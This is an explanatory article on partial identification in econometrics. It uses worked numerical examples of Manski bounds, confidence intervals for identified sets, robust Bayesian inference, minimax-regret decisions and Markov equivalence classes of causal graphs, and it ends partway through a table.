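When no feasible measurement or believable assumption would identify a quantity, a researcher can still report its identified set. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called *partial identification*, in work beginning in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes a procedure in which the researcher first finds the identified set using the data alone, then adds assumptions and reports how each one changes the set. Adding assumptions may eventually lead to an exact answer, but the purpose is to show how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

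One of Manski's first examples was a study in which researchers interviewed homeless people and looked for them again six months later to see whether they had a home. Suppose the researchers find 80% of them, and half of those have a home. Then between 40% and 60% of the whole group have a home, depending on how many of the missing people do. Unlike in the earlier survey example, the outcome can only be yes or no, which limits how much the missing people can change the result.

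Bounding an unidentifiable quantity is older than Manski's work. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, traces it to Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 studied the slope of a line relating two variables that are both measured with error. If the true slope is positive, regressing the first variable on the second gives a slope that is too low, while regressing the second on the first and inverting the result gives one that is too high. For example, if both variables have variance 4 and their covariance is 2, the true slope lies between 0.5 and 2. Tamer notes that early results like this had almost no influence on applied economics before the 1990s.

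### The effect of a treatment, with no assumptions

Suppose 40% of a population receive a treatment and 70% of them succeed, while 50% of the untreated succeed. We want to estimate the *average treatment effect*, which is the success rate if everyone were treated minus the success rate if nobody were.

This is also a missing-data problem, because we see each person's outcome under only one of the two conditions. Let p be the share of the untreated who would have succeeded with the treatment, and q the share of the treated who would have succeeded without it. Then

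success rate if everyone is treated = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6p = 0.28 + 0.6p

success rate if nobody is treated = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4q = 0.30 + 0.4q

average effect = −0.02 + 0.6p − 0.4q

The data do not constrain p or q, so each could be anything from 0 to 1. The effect is smallest, at −0.42, when p = 0 and q = 1, and largest, at 0.58, when p = 1 and q = 0.

The width of this interval is 1, whatever the numbers. If a share π of people receive the treatment, p can move the effect by up to 1 − π and q by up to π, and these add up to 1. Tabarrok (2008), in *Manski Bounds*, points out that the effect could have been anywhere from −1 to 1 before we saw any data, so the data halve the range. However, any interval of width 1 between −1 and 1 contains zero, so without assumptions the data never show whether a treatment helps or harms on average.

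The width is 1 only if everyone receives one of the two options being compared. Under Molinari's more general formula, the width would be 1.2 if 40% of people received the treatment, 40% received nothing and 20% received something else. As with missing survey answers, the outcome must also have a limited range. For a test scored from 0 to 100, the interval is 100 points wide.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

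Suppose we are willing to assume that the treatment never harms anyone, which Manski calls *monotone treatment response*. To see what this does, we can list the kinds of people who might be in each observed group:

| Observed group | Share of everyone | Who they could be |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, succeeded | 28% | People the treatment helps, or who succeed either way |
| Treated, failed | 12% | People the treatment harms, or who fail either way |
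| Untreated, succeeded | 30% | People the treatment would harm, or who succeed either way |
| Untreated, failed | 30% | People the treatment would help, or who fail either way |

The average effect is the share of people the treatment would help minus the share it would harm. Without assumptions, the treatment could help up to 58% of people and harm nobody, or harm up to 42% and help nobody, so the effect lies between −0.42 and 0.58, as before. If we assume the treatment never harms anyone, the effect lies between 0 and 0.58. The lower limit of zero comes entirely from that assumption, so citing it as evidence that the treatment is harmless would be circular.

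Next, suppose the people who sign up for treatment are more motivated, so that on average they would do at least as well as the others with or without it. Economists call this assumption *monotone treatment selection*. It implies that the untreated people would succeed at most 70% of the time if they were treated, so p is at most 0.7. The treated people would succeed at least 50% of the time if they were not treated, so q is at least 0.5. The largest possible effect is now −0.02 + 0.42 − 0.20 = 0.2.

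Random assignment would make the two groups alike on average, so p would be 0.7 and q would be 0.5. Here is the whole sequence:

| Assumption | p | q | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.42 to 0.58 |
| The treatment never harms | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.58 |
| Also, the treated would do at least as well under either condition | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.2 |
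| Random assignment | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A simple comparison of the two groups also gives 0.2, the difference between 70% and 50%. Under the motivation story, that is the most the treatment could achieve. But if doctors had given the treatment to the sickest patients, those patients would on average do no better than the others, with or without it. Then p would be at least 0.7 and q at most 0.5, so the effect would lie between 0.2 and 0.58, and the simple comparison would give the least the treatment could achieve. It is therefore important to know whether the treated patients were likely to do better or worse than the others to begin with.

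Data of this kind can refute the two monotonicity assumptions together, but not either one alone. If only 45% of the treated had succeeded, the first assumption would require p to be at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.45.

### Combining the bounds from several groups

A variable that affects who receives a treatment, but not how people would respond to it, can narrow the bounds further. Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, gives an example in which a random offer encourages people to enrol in a programme. We want to know how many people would succeed if everyone enrolled:

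| Group | Enrolled and succeeded | Did not enrol | Success rate if everyone enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 11% | 62% | 11% to 73% |
| Offer | 28% | 33% | 28% to 62% |

The lower limit in each row assumes that everyone who did not enrol would have failed, and the upper limit assumes that they would all have succeeded. Because the offer was random, the true rate should be the same in both groups, as long as the offer itself has no effect on success. The true rate must therefore lie in both ranges, so it is between 28% and 62%. If we ignored the offer and pooled everyone, the range would be 15% to 71%.

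Molinari calls these *intersection bounds*. They can also show that an assumption is false, because if the two ranges did not overlap, no single success rate could be right for both groups.

### Juvenile offenders in Utah

Tabarrok works through a study by Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin of 13,197 juvenile offenders in Utah between 1970 and 1974. Judges sent 11% of them to residential treatment, and 77% of those reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the rest. The simple comparison suggests that residential treatment raised reoffending by 18 percentage points. With no assumptions, the effect could be anywhere from a reduction of 56 percentage points to an increase of 44.

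Manski and Nagin compared two assumptions about the judges. In the first, judges correctly predicted which option would make each young person less likely to reoffend, and chose it. In the second, they sent the worst offenders to residential treatment whether or not it would help. These are the resulting bounds for offenders with different numbers of earlier referrals to the juvenile justice system:

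| Earlier referrals | No assumption | Judges chose the better option | Judges sent the worst offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.48 to 0.52 | −0.02 to 0.50 | −0.48 to 0.09 |
| One | −0.65 to 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.65 to 0.07 |
| Two or more | −0.65 to 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.13 | −0.65 to 0.02 |

Under the first assumption, that judges always chose the better option, residential treatment could have helped only the 11% of offenders who received it. Of those, 77% reoffended anyway, so at most about 2.5% of all offenders could have benefited.

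Manski and Nagin then used differences between judicial districts in the same way as the random offer above, assuming that the effect of treatment did not depend on the district:

| Earlier referrals | Judges chose the better option | Judges sent the worst offenders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 to 0.46 | −0.43 to 0.03 |
| One | 0.07 to 0.19 | −0.59 to −0.08 |
| Two or more | 0.02 to 0.06 | −0.62 to −0.11 |

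For anyone with an earlier referral, residential treatment now definitely increases reoffending under one assumption and definitely reduces it under the other. Tabarrok concludes that the results depend much more on the assumptions about judges than on the data. Finding out how the judges made their decisions would probably do more to settle the question than collecting more records of the same kind.

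### Assumptions of adjustable strength: right-to-carry laws

A researcher can also vary the strength of an assumption. Manski and Pepper (2018) did this in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, which studies laws that let people carry concealed handguns in public. Dozens of earlier studies had reached no consensus on whether these laws increase crime.

Such a disagreement could arise from different assumptions about what would have happened without the law. Suppose a state's murder rate was 9.5 per 100,000 people before it passed the law and 10 afterwards, when a neighbouring state without the law had a rate of 11. The law raised the state's rate by 0.5 if the rate would otherwise have stayed the same, but lowered it by 1 if the rate would otherwise have matched the neighbour's. Each assumption gives an exact answer, but they cannot both be true, and neither is very plausible.

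Manski and Pepper replaced exact equalities with *bounded variation*, which limits how much crime rates could have differed between places or over time. Here is what some limits would imply in the invented example:

| Assumption about the rate without the law | That rate | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 of the neighbour's | 9 to 13 | −3 to 1 |
| Within 1 of the earlier rate | 8.5 to 10.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
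| Both | 9 to 10.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| Within 0.4 of the earlier rate | 9.1 to 9.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Anyone who claims from the before-and-after comparison that the law increased murders must therefore argue that the rate would have risen by less than 0.5 without the law, which readers can judge for themselves.

Manski and Pepper applied this approach to violent and property crime in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. Under the assumptions they considered worth taking seriously, the laws increased some crimes and decreased others, and for some crimes the effect varied over time. A single overall estimate would not show these differences.

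### Sharp bounds and outer sets

Bounds are *sharp* if they describe the identified set exactly. The interval from −0.42 to 0.58 is sharp, because every effect in it corresponds to some p and q between 0 and 1. An *outer set* contains the whole identified set and may contain other values. If we made both monotonicity assumptions but derived the bounds from only the first, we would report 0 to 0.58, which is an outer set for the sharp interval of 0 to 0.2.

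Terminology varies. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, call any set that must contain the true value "an identified set" and the smallest such set "the sharp identified set".

Researchers can easily report an outer set by accident. Molinari gives an example in which two-thirds of people answer a survey and their answers are spread evenly between 0 and 3. The share of the whole population below 1 could be anything from 2/9 to 5/9, and the share below 2 anything from 4/9 to 7/9. Each range is sharp on its own, but the share below 1 cannot be 5/9 while the share below 2 is 6/9. That would leave only 1/9 of the population between 1 and 2, and the people who answered already account for 2/9. Treating the two ranges as independent therefore gives an outer set for the distribution.

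An outer set is enough if we can answer the question with it. In the worked example, the outer set of 0 to 0.58 rules out a negative effect. But if the treatment is worth its cost only when it raises the success rate by at least 25 percentage points, we need the sharp interval to see that it is not worthwhile. We are also less likely to detect false assumptions with an outer set. If the assumptions contradict the data, the sharp set is empty, but an outer set may still contain plausible values.

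Kline and Tamer argue that researchers should not choose their assumptions to get sharp bounds, just as they should not choose them to get an exact answer. Bounds are sharp only relative to the stated assumptions, and researchers usually believe more than they state. An outer set based on everything they believe may be more useful than a sharp set based only on the beliefs that are mathematically convenient.

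### When a model allows several outcomes

An identified set can also arise because a theory does not fully predict the outcome. Ho and Rosen (2015), in *Partial Identification in Applied Research*, illustrate this with a study of airlines by Federico Ciliberto and Elie Tamer. An airline flies a route if it expects a profit, but its profit depends on whether a competitor flies the route too. Some routes can support either of two airlines but not both. The theory then allows two equilibria, one for each airline, and does not predict which will occur.

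Suppose airline A's profit on a route without a competitor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and B's is independent and has the same distribution. Competition lowers A's profit by a and B's by b. Both airlines fly a route if A's profit without a competitor exceeds a and B's exceeds b, which happens on a share (1 − a)(1 − b) of routes. Only A can fly on a share (1 − a)b, only B can on a share a(1 − b), and either could, but not both, on the remaining ab.

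If both airlines fly 25% of the routes, A alone flies 45% and B alone flies 30%, then

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.25

(1 − a)b ≤ 0.45 ≤ (1 − a)b + ab

The inequalities appear because A may have won all, some or none of the routes that either airline could have served. Solving them puts a between 0.30 and 0.55 and b between 0.45 and 0.64, and a higher a always goes with a lower b. Assuming that A always wins the contested routes gives a = 0.55 and b = 0.45, while assuming that B always wins them gives a = 0.30 and b = 0.64. Economists used to get exact answers by adding a rule of this kind, or by assuming that airlines decide in a particular order. Ho and Rosen point out that theory often gives little guidance on which rule to choose.

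### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

A common objection is that bounds are often too wide to support a decision. This is a fair criticism of the no-assumption bounds on a treatment effect, which always include zero. But even these bounds exclude some effects. In the worked example, they rule out a 60-percentage-point increase in the success rate.

The no-assumption bounds are meant as a starting point. Stronger assumptions can narrow the interval, but under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" they also make the conclusion less credible. Reporting the whole sequence of intervals lets readers stop at the last assumption they accept. Someone who believes that the treatment never harms but knows nothing about who signed up for it can use the interval from 0 to 0.58 and ignore the narrower ones.

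Kline and Tamer describe what researchers tend to do instead of bounding a quantity they cannot identify exactly. Some abandon the question, which wastes the information they have. Others add an assumption they find hard to justify, which gives a precise answer that readers have little reason to believe. In the Utah study, a researcher who adopted one assumption about the judges without mentioning the other could have published a confident but possibly false conclusion. Collecting better data is often the most convincing response, but it can be expensive or impossible.

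Bounds can still be too wide to answer the question after the researcher has added every credible assumption. Reporting an exact estimate would then hide that the data and available knowledge are insufficient. All the intervals here treat the observed percentages as exact, so allowing for sampling error would widen them.

### Computing bounds automatically

The worked example is simple enough to solve by hand, but bounds for more complicated problems can take a skilled researcher a long time to derive. A small change in the problem can then make the result unusable. In the 1990s, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl showed that a computer can derive such bounds for some problems with discrete variables.

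Bellot writes out the program for a yes-or-no treatment and outcome. There are four types of people: those the treatment helps, those it harms, those who succeed either way and those who fail either way. Each type may be treated or untreated, which makes eight groups whose shares of the population are unknown. In the worked example, the data fix four sums of two shares each, such as the 28% who were treated and succeeded. Assuming that the treatment never harms anyone sets two shares to zero, and the assumption about who signs up adds two inequalities. The effect and all these constraints are linear in the unknown shares, so standard *linear programming* software can find the smallest and largest possible effect.

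Other problems are harder because they involve products of unknown shares. Suppose a treatment works by changing an intermediate variable, which then changes the outcome, and the hidden causes of the two steps are independent. The share of people who respond at both steps is then the share who respond at the first times the share who respond at the second, so the optimization problem is no longer linear.

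*An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2024) showed that essentially every problem of this kind with discrete variables can be written as a *polynomial program*, an optimisation problem that allows products of unknowns. Ordinary optimisation software can stop before it finds the true minimum or maximum of such a program. It then reports an inner set, a range that is too narrow and may exclude the true value.

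Their Python package, autobounds, avoids this by replacing the program with an easier one whose bounds are certain to contain the true ones. It divides the possibilities into smaller regions and discards those that cannot contain the minimum or maximum. The bounds narrow as this continues. If the user stops early, the package returns an outer set and a figure for how much narrower it could still become. Duarte and colleagues' examples took seconds, but polynomial programs are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them quickly.

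In November 2026, Bellot gave a test for whether the simpler linear program is enough, which a researcher can apply in advance to a diagram of which variables affect which others. If each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two such causes, the test shows exactly when one linear program gives sharp bounds. Bellot's package, partialid, uses the linear program when it can and a slower method otherwise. For a job-training dataset, assuming that training never prevents anyone from getting a job, the package puts the share of people who would be employed if everyone were trained between 55.7% and 85.7%. The lower figure is the employment rate in the data, because under that assumption training everyone could not reduce it.

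The original version of autobounds accepted only discrete data and often gave confidence intervals too wide to use. *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) extends it to continuous outcomes by dividing them into increasingly narrow bins. The paper also adds a way to adjust for background variables and, in simulations, reduces the part of the interval due to sampling error by a factor of 3.8 to 7.1.

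Cooper and colleagues then used the software to re-examine published studies. One study, on the effects of bombing in the Vietnam War, relied on a variable assumed to influence the outcome only through the bombing. The software showed that this assumption contradicted the data, although researchers often describe assumptions of this kind as untestable. Another study tested whether voting becomes a habit, using a randomised campaign that encouraged people to vote. Its main conclusion no longer held if the campaign had even a slight direct effect on voting in later elections.

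The same calculations can help researchers decide what to measure next. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats the result of each possible experiment as an extra constraint on the program and looks for the experiments that would narrow the bounds. In the worked example, the no-assumption interval is 1 wide, with 0.6 of that width due to not knowing p and 0.4 due to not knowing q. Treating a random sample of the people who would otherwise go untreated would reveal p and reduce the width to 0.4. Withholding treatment from a random sample of the people who would otherwise receive it would reveal q and reduce the width only to 0.6.

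## Estimating a set from a sample, and deciding with it

The bounds in the previous section treat the observed percentages as exact, but researchers usually estimate them from a sample. If the researchers in Manski's homelessness study interviewed 400 people, found 320 of them six months later and learned that 160 of those had a home, their estimate of the identified set would be 40% to 60%, as before. Each end would have a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/400), or about 2.4 percentage points.

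A larger sample would shrink the standard errors but not the 20-point gap between the ends, which comes from the missing people. Molinari recommends reporting the estimated set beside the confidence interval, so that readers can see how much of the interval's width comes from sampling error and how much from missing data.

### Covering the whole set or the true value

A 95% confidence interval for the whole set should contain both ends of the true set in 95% of samples. Extending the estimated set by 1.96 standard errors in each direction achieves this, because it leaves a 2.5% chance of missing each end.

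In *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, Imbens and Manski (2004) pointed out that a shorter interval is enough to cover the true share, because it is a single number. If the true share is 40%, the interval will miss it only if the estimated lower end is too high. For the interval to fall entirely below 40%, the estimated upper end would have to be about ten standard errors too low. The whole 5% chance of error can therefore go to the lower end, which requires 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. The same argument applies to the upper end if the true share is 60%. Since the researchers don't know which end the truth is near, they use 1.645 standard errors at both.

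If the percentages stayed the same in larger samples, the 95% intervals would be:

| People in the study | For the whole set | For the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 35.2% to 64.8% | 36.0% to 64.0% |
| 4,000 | 38.5% to 61.5% | 38.7% to 61.3% |
| 40,000 | 39.5% to 60.5% | 39.6% to 60.4% |

Even an unlimited sample would leave an interval 20 points wide. Tracking down 40 of the 80 missing people would narrow the interval for the true share to about 18 points, whatever their answers were.

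The choice of interval depends on its use. The shorter one contains both ends of the set in only about 90% of samples. Molinari cites an argument by Henry and Onatski that a policymaker who wants to guard against the worst case may prefer to cover the whole set, since the worst case could be at either end. She also describes surveys in which people give a range when asked how likely an event is. Such a person has no single true belief, so the researcher wants to estimate the range itself.

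### When the set is nearly a point

The argument for 1.645 fails if the two ends are close together, because the interval can then miss the true value on either side. With a 5% chance of missing on each side, it covers the true value only 90% of the time.

The 1.645 rule can also give an absurd result, in which losing data makes the interval narrower. Suppose about half of the 400 people have homes. If the researchers find everyone, the usual 95% interval is 9.8 percentage points wide. If they fail to find one person, the 1.645 rule gives an interval only 8.5 points wide.

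Imbens and Manski's solution is to let the multiplier c depend on the width of the set. If w is the width divided by the standard error, c solves

Φ(c + w) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table compares this with always using 1.645:

| Width of the set, in standard errors | Coverage with 1.645 | Corrected multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 1.96 |
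| 0.5 | 93.4% | 1.77 |
| 1 | 94.6% | 1.68 |
| 2 | 95.0% | 1.65 |

In a study of 400 people, the correction matters only if fewer than about 20 are missing. But collecting more data doesn't eliminate the problem in general, because at any sample size some sets are narrow compared with the standard error.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, noticed that the general version of this result relies on a hidden assumption that the set's width is estimated unusually precisely when it is close to zero. Missing data meet this condition, since a study in which nobody can go missing will always show a width of exactly zero. But if the two ends come from separate samples, the estimated width will be noisy even when the true width is zero. One solution, which Molinari attributes to a later paper by Stoye, is to test whether the ends are close together and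 use the two-sided multiplier if they are, otherwise the one-sided multiplier.

### Testing each candidate value

Many identified sets are not intervals. In the airline example, the set consisted of pairs (a, b) that satisfied an equation and some inequalities. Canay and Shaikh (2016) survey methods for such problems in *Practical and Theoretical Advances in Inference for Partially Identified Models*. The researcher writes the model's restrictions as inequalities between averages, tests every candidate value against them, and keeps those the test does not reject.

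In the homelessness study, the true share must be at least the share of people found with a home, and at most that share plus the share missing. A candidate of 37% is 3 points below the lower bound in the sample, but this is only 1.2 standard errors, so the test keeps it. A candidate of 35% is 2.0 standard errors below the bound, so the test rejects it. Repeating this for every candidate gives the interval from 36% to 64% again.

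The hard part is choosing the threshold. With more inequalities, there is a greater chance that sampling error will make at least one appear violated. If a model implies ten inequalities whose sampling errors are independent, and the true value satisfies all of them with equality, the threshold must be 2.57 standard errors to keep the overall error rate at 5%. But if nine of them hold by a wide margin, only one could plausibly appear violated, and 1.645 is enough. The researcher doesn't know the true margins, and Canay and Shaikh describe several ways to deal with this:

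- **Least favourable:** assume every inequality holds with equality. This is safe but tends to give large confidence sets.
- **Moment selection:** ignore any inequality that the sample satisfies by a wide enough margin. Theory gives little guidance on how wide that should be. A refined version chooses the cutoff by a rule and corrects for the resulting error, but its published tables cover at most ten inequalities.
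- **Subsampling:** recalculate the test statistic on many smaller parts of the sample. The results can be poor if the parts are the wrong size.
- **Two-step:** use a small part of the permitted error, such as 0.5% out of 5%, to put limits on the true margins, then use the rest for the test. This remains practical with many inequalities.

The two-step method seems the best default for large problems. It avoids the arbitrary cutoff, and in a small simulation study that Canay and Shaikh cite, it detected false candidates about as well as the alternatives or better.

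If a researcher cares about only one parameter, the range read off a confidence set for all the parameters can be much wider than necessary. Molinari gives the example of an ordinary regression with ten uncorrelated coefficient estimates. The joint 95% set extends 4.28 standard errors in each direction for any one coefficient, although 1.96 would be enough for that coefficient alone. Profiling the parameter, as in the enzyme example but with the size of the violations in place of the misfit, avoids much of this excess width.

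### Priors that the data never revise

Bayesian methods produce a probability distribution even when the data identify only a set of possible values. In the homelessness study, suppose the sample is so large that the percentages are exact. The share of people with a home is then 0.4 + 0.2q, where q is the share of the missing people who have one. More data of the same kind cannot change anyone's beliefs about q, so those beliefs determine how the probability is distributed within the identified set.

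Here are the results for three researchers with different priors for q. The first prior has a density proportional to (1 − q)², the second is flat, and the third has a density proportional to q².

| Belief about the missing people | 95% credible interval for the share with a home | Probability that most people have a home |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly homeless | 40.0% to 52.6% | 12.5% |
| Any share equally likely | 40.5% to 59.5% | 50% |
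| Mostly housed | 47.4% to 60.0% | 87.5% |

All three researchers have unlimited data but disagree about whether most people have a home. Their intervals are also all narrower than the identified set. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed that this is typical in large samples, where regions of highest posterior density leave out part of the estimated identified set, while confidence sets extend beyond it. If the true share is 59%, the first researcher's interval will never include it.

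These researchers all applied Bayes' rule correctly, and someone with good evidence about the missing people should use it. But readers may wrongly think the data produced the narrow interval.

Comparing the prior with the posterior does not reliably reveal the problem. In the model y = abx, suppose a researcher considers all values of a and b between 0 and 10 equally likely, then learns that ab = 6. The median for a falls from 5 to about 2.4, which looks like evidence about a. The data rule out values of a below 0.6, since b would have to exceed 10, but the relative probabilities of the remaining pairs come entirely from the prior.

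In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) propose using many priors at once. The researcher chooses one prior for the quantities that the data can revise, here the share of people found and the share of those found who have a home. For everything else, the researcher allows every prior consistent with the identified set and reports the range of answers.

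With the original 400 people and a nearly flat prior for the observed shares, the probability that at least 38% have a home is at least 79%, whatever one believes about the missing people. The probability that most people have a home depends on that belief and could be almost anything from 0 to 100%. The average estimate ranges from 40% to 60%. The interval from 35.2% to 64.8% has at least 95% probability under every prior, and it matches the confidence interval for the whole set. Giacomini and Kitagawa proved that such intervals have the correct coverage in large samples under certain conditions, so the method is useful to non-Bayesians too.

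They also suggest measuring how much a single prior narrows the interval. With unlimited data, the interval is 12.6 points wide for the researcher who believes the missing people are mostly homeless and 20 points wide when all priors are allowed, so this prior narrows it by 37%.

Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to a standard model of how monetary policy affects the economy. Economists often restrict such models only by specifying the direction of some effects. These restrictions alone revealed little, so the usual Bayesian results depended largely on the prior.

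Allowing every prior can be too cautious, because it means allowing even the belief that every missing person is homeless. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) argues that researchers often know enough to rule out some priors but not enough to justify a single one, and develops a method for these cases.

### How a false assumption can make the set too narrow

A narrow identified set can mean that the data are informative, but it can also mean that an assumption is wrong. Suppose the researchers offered a randomly chosen half of the people a payment for the second interview, and found 90% of that half but only 70% of the other. If the payment had no effect on whether people had a home, the true share must lie in the ranges for both halves, as in the earlier example of the random offer. Here are four possible results, all of which give 40% to 60% when pooled:

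| Result | Range in the paid half | Range in the unpaid half | Values in both ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% to 55% | 35% to 65% | 45% to 55% |
| B | 52% to 62% | 28% to 58% | 52% to 58% |
| C | 55% to 65% | 25% to 55% | 55% only |
| D | 58% to 68% | 22% to 52% | None |

Now suppose some people used the payment to rent a room, so that the true share was 60% in the paid half and 45% in the unpaid half, which is consistent with Result C. A researcher who assumed the payment had no effect would report exactly 55%, which is wrong for both halves. As the payment's effect grows, the ranges overlap less and the answer looks more precise, until the set becomes empty.

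Molinari describes the same problem in models that assume a straight-line relationship, which Ponomareva and Tamer studied. She warns that mild misspecification can also make confidence sets too small, so an extremely precise result is a reason to recheck the assumptions.

An empty set, as in result D, shows that at least one assumption is false if the gap is too large to be sampling error. With 200 people in each half, the 6-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 in each half, it would be 3.8 standard errors. For more complicated models, a common test rejects the assumptions if the confidence set is empty. Molinari notes that Bugni, Canay and Shi designed a more powerful test for this purpose.

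The test does not show which assumption is false. In result D, the payment might have affected housing, or the two halves might have differed because someone failed to follow the random assignment. The test also cannot check assumptions that no data could contradict, such as the assumption that the missing people resemble those who were found.

Masten and Poirier suggest relaxing the assumptions until the set is no longer empty. In result D, the payment must have raised the share with a home by at least 6 points. If the effect was exactly 6 points, the share with a home without a payment is 52%. If the effect could be anywhere from 6 to 10 points, that share is between 48% and 52%. The 52% figure should not be the headline result, because the smallest effect that reconciles the data may not be the true one. The range for the unpaid half alone, 22% to 52%, does not depend on any assumption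 about the payment.

### Choosing an action

Sometimes the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect a decision. Suppose a city will open a winter shelter if at least 30 of every 100 people in the study's population need a bed. The identified set implies that between 40 and 60 do, and allowing for sampling error widens the range to about 35 to 65. Both ranges are entirely above 30, so the city should open the shelter.

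The number of beds is harder to choose. Say each bed costs the city 1 unit, used or not, and each person without a bed costs it 4 units. The city's *regret* is the extra cost compared with ordering exactly the number needed, which is 1 unit for each unnecessary bed and 3 for each missing bed. Under the *minimax regret* rule, the city chooses the order whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the city orders d beds per 100 people, its regret is d − 40 if the need turns out to be 40, and 3(60 − d) if it turns out to be 60. These are equal at d = 55, where both are 15. Other approaches give different answers:

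| Approach | Beds per 100 people | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the missing people resemble the others | 50 | 30 |
| Use the prior that they are mostly homeless | 58 | 18 |
| Use the prior that they are mostly housed | 47 | 39 |
| Minimise the highest possible cost | 60 | 20 |
| Minimax regret | 55 | 15 |

Assuming that the missing people resemble the others is common practice, but it would be a poor choice here unless the city had evidence for it. It ignores that ordering too few beds costs more than ordering too many. Each of the two Bayesian orders minimises the expected cost under its prior, and would be sensible if the city trusted that prior. Minimising the highest possible cost prepares only for the greatest need. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) reviews methods for making decisions with many priors. These methods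 suit a city that has some information about the missing people but does not completely trust any single prior.

Minimax regret has its own weaknesses. It depends heavily on the ends of the set, however implausible they are, so a false assumption that makes the set too narrow can lead to a bad decision. Allowing for sampling error by using the 95% interval for the whole set would raise the order from 55 beds to 57. The rule also compares each action with the best available alternative, so adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others it selects.

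Manski has used minimax regret to study treatment decisions. In the earlier treatment example, the average effect could be anywhere from −0.42 to 0.58. A health service that treats a share s of future patients has a regret of 0.58(1 − s) if the true effect is 0.58, and 0.42s if it is −0.42. The largest possible regret is smallest when these are equal, at s = 0.58. It is then about 0.24, compared with 0.42 for treating everyone and 0.58 for treating nobody. Choosing the treated patients at random would also reveal the average effect, so the service could make a better decision for later patients, although treating only some patients may seem unfair.

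## Reporting sets of graphs, sets of models and sets of analyses

Most of the identified sets discussed so far have been ranges of numbers. Sometimes the set contains separate structures, such as different causal diagrams. A researcher can then list the structures or work out what each one implies for a particular quantity.

### Causal graphs that fit the same data

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. Suppose X, Y and Z each have variance one, X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, and Y and Z have a correlation of 0.5. If all the effects are linear, four graphs that link X to Y and Y to Z have these implications:

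| Graph | Correlation of X and Z | The same, holding Y fixed | Effect on Z of raising X by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| X←Y←Z | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| X←Y→Z | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| X→Y←Z | 0 | negative | 0 |

In the first three graphs, X and Z are related only through Y, so they are independent among cases with the same Y. In the last, they are independent overall but dependent among cases with the same Y. For example, rain and a sprinkler can both wet the grass. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained.

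In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) explain why data cannot distinguish the first three graphs. By Bayes' rule, P(x)·P(y|x) = P(y)·P(x|y), so reversing the first arrow only changes how we write the same distribution. A *collider* is a variable that two arrows point into, such as Y in the last graph, and it is uncoupled if no link joins the two causes. Verma and Pearl's general rule is that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links and the same uncoupled colliders. All the graphs equivalent to one another form a *Markov equivalence class*.

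An observed correlation of 0.4 between X and Z rules out the last graph. The identified set for the effect of X on Z is then {0, 0.4}, which does not include 0.2. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) has a similar example, in which even unlimited observational data cannot distinguish between the two values. An experiment that sets X could distinguish between them, because Z would respond only in the first graph.

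### One partly directed graph for the whole class

Verma and Pearl represent a class by a single graph, with an arrow wherever an edge has the same direction in every member and a plain line wherever its direction varies. Researchers now call this graph a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG). For the three equivalent graphs above, it is X—Y—Z. We can recover the members by directing the lines in every way that creates no loop and no new uncoupled collider.

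Some arrows follow from others. If A→C←B is an uncoupled collider and D is linked only to C, an arrow from D to C would create another uncoupled collider, A→C←D. The arrow must therefore go from C to D in every member of the class.

To estimate the CPDAG, the widely used PC algorithm links two variables unless it finds that they are independent given some set of other variables. It then finds the colliders and adds the arrows they force. The algorithm assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that no effects exactly cancel. If X raised Z by 0.4 through Y but also lowered it by 0.4 directly, X and Z would look unrelated and the algorithm would miss the direct link.

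### Listing the effects that a class allows

If we know the graph, we can estimate the total effect of X on Y in a linear model with normal noise by regressing Y on X and X's direct causes, or *parents*, and taking the coefficient of X. If Y is one of the parents, the effect is zero. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) extended this to unknown graphs. Its method, IDA, estimates the CPDAG, finds every set of parents X could have, and runs one regression for each set.

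In their example, the undirected links form the chain X₃—X₂—X₁—X₄. There are eight ways to direct them, but four create a new collider. In each of the other four, the arrows lead away from a single starting variable. To add some numbers, suppose each variable has variance one, neighbours in the chain have a correlation of 0.5, and Y = 4X₃ + 4X₄ + noise:

| Arrows start at | Parents of X₁ | Effect of X₁ on Y |
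|---|---|---|
| X₁ | none | 3 |
| X₂ | X₂ | 2 |
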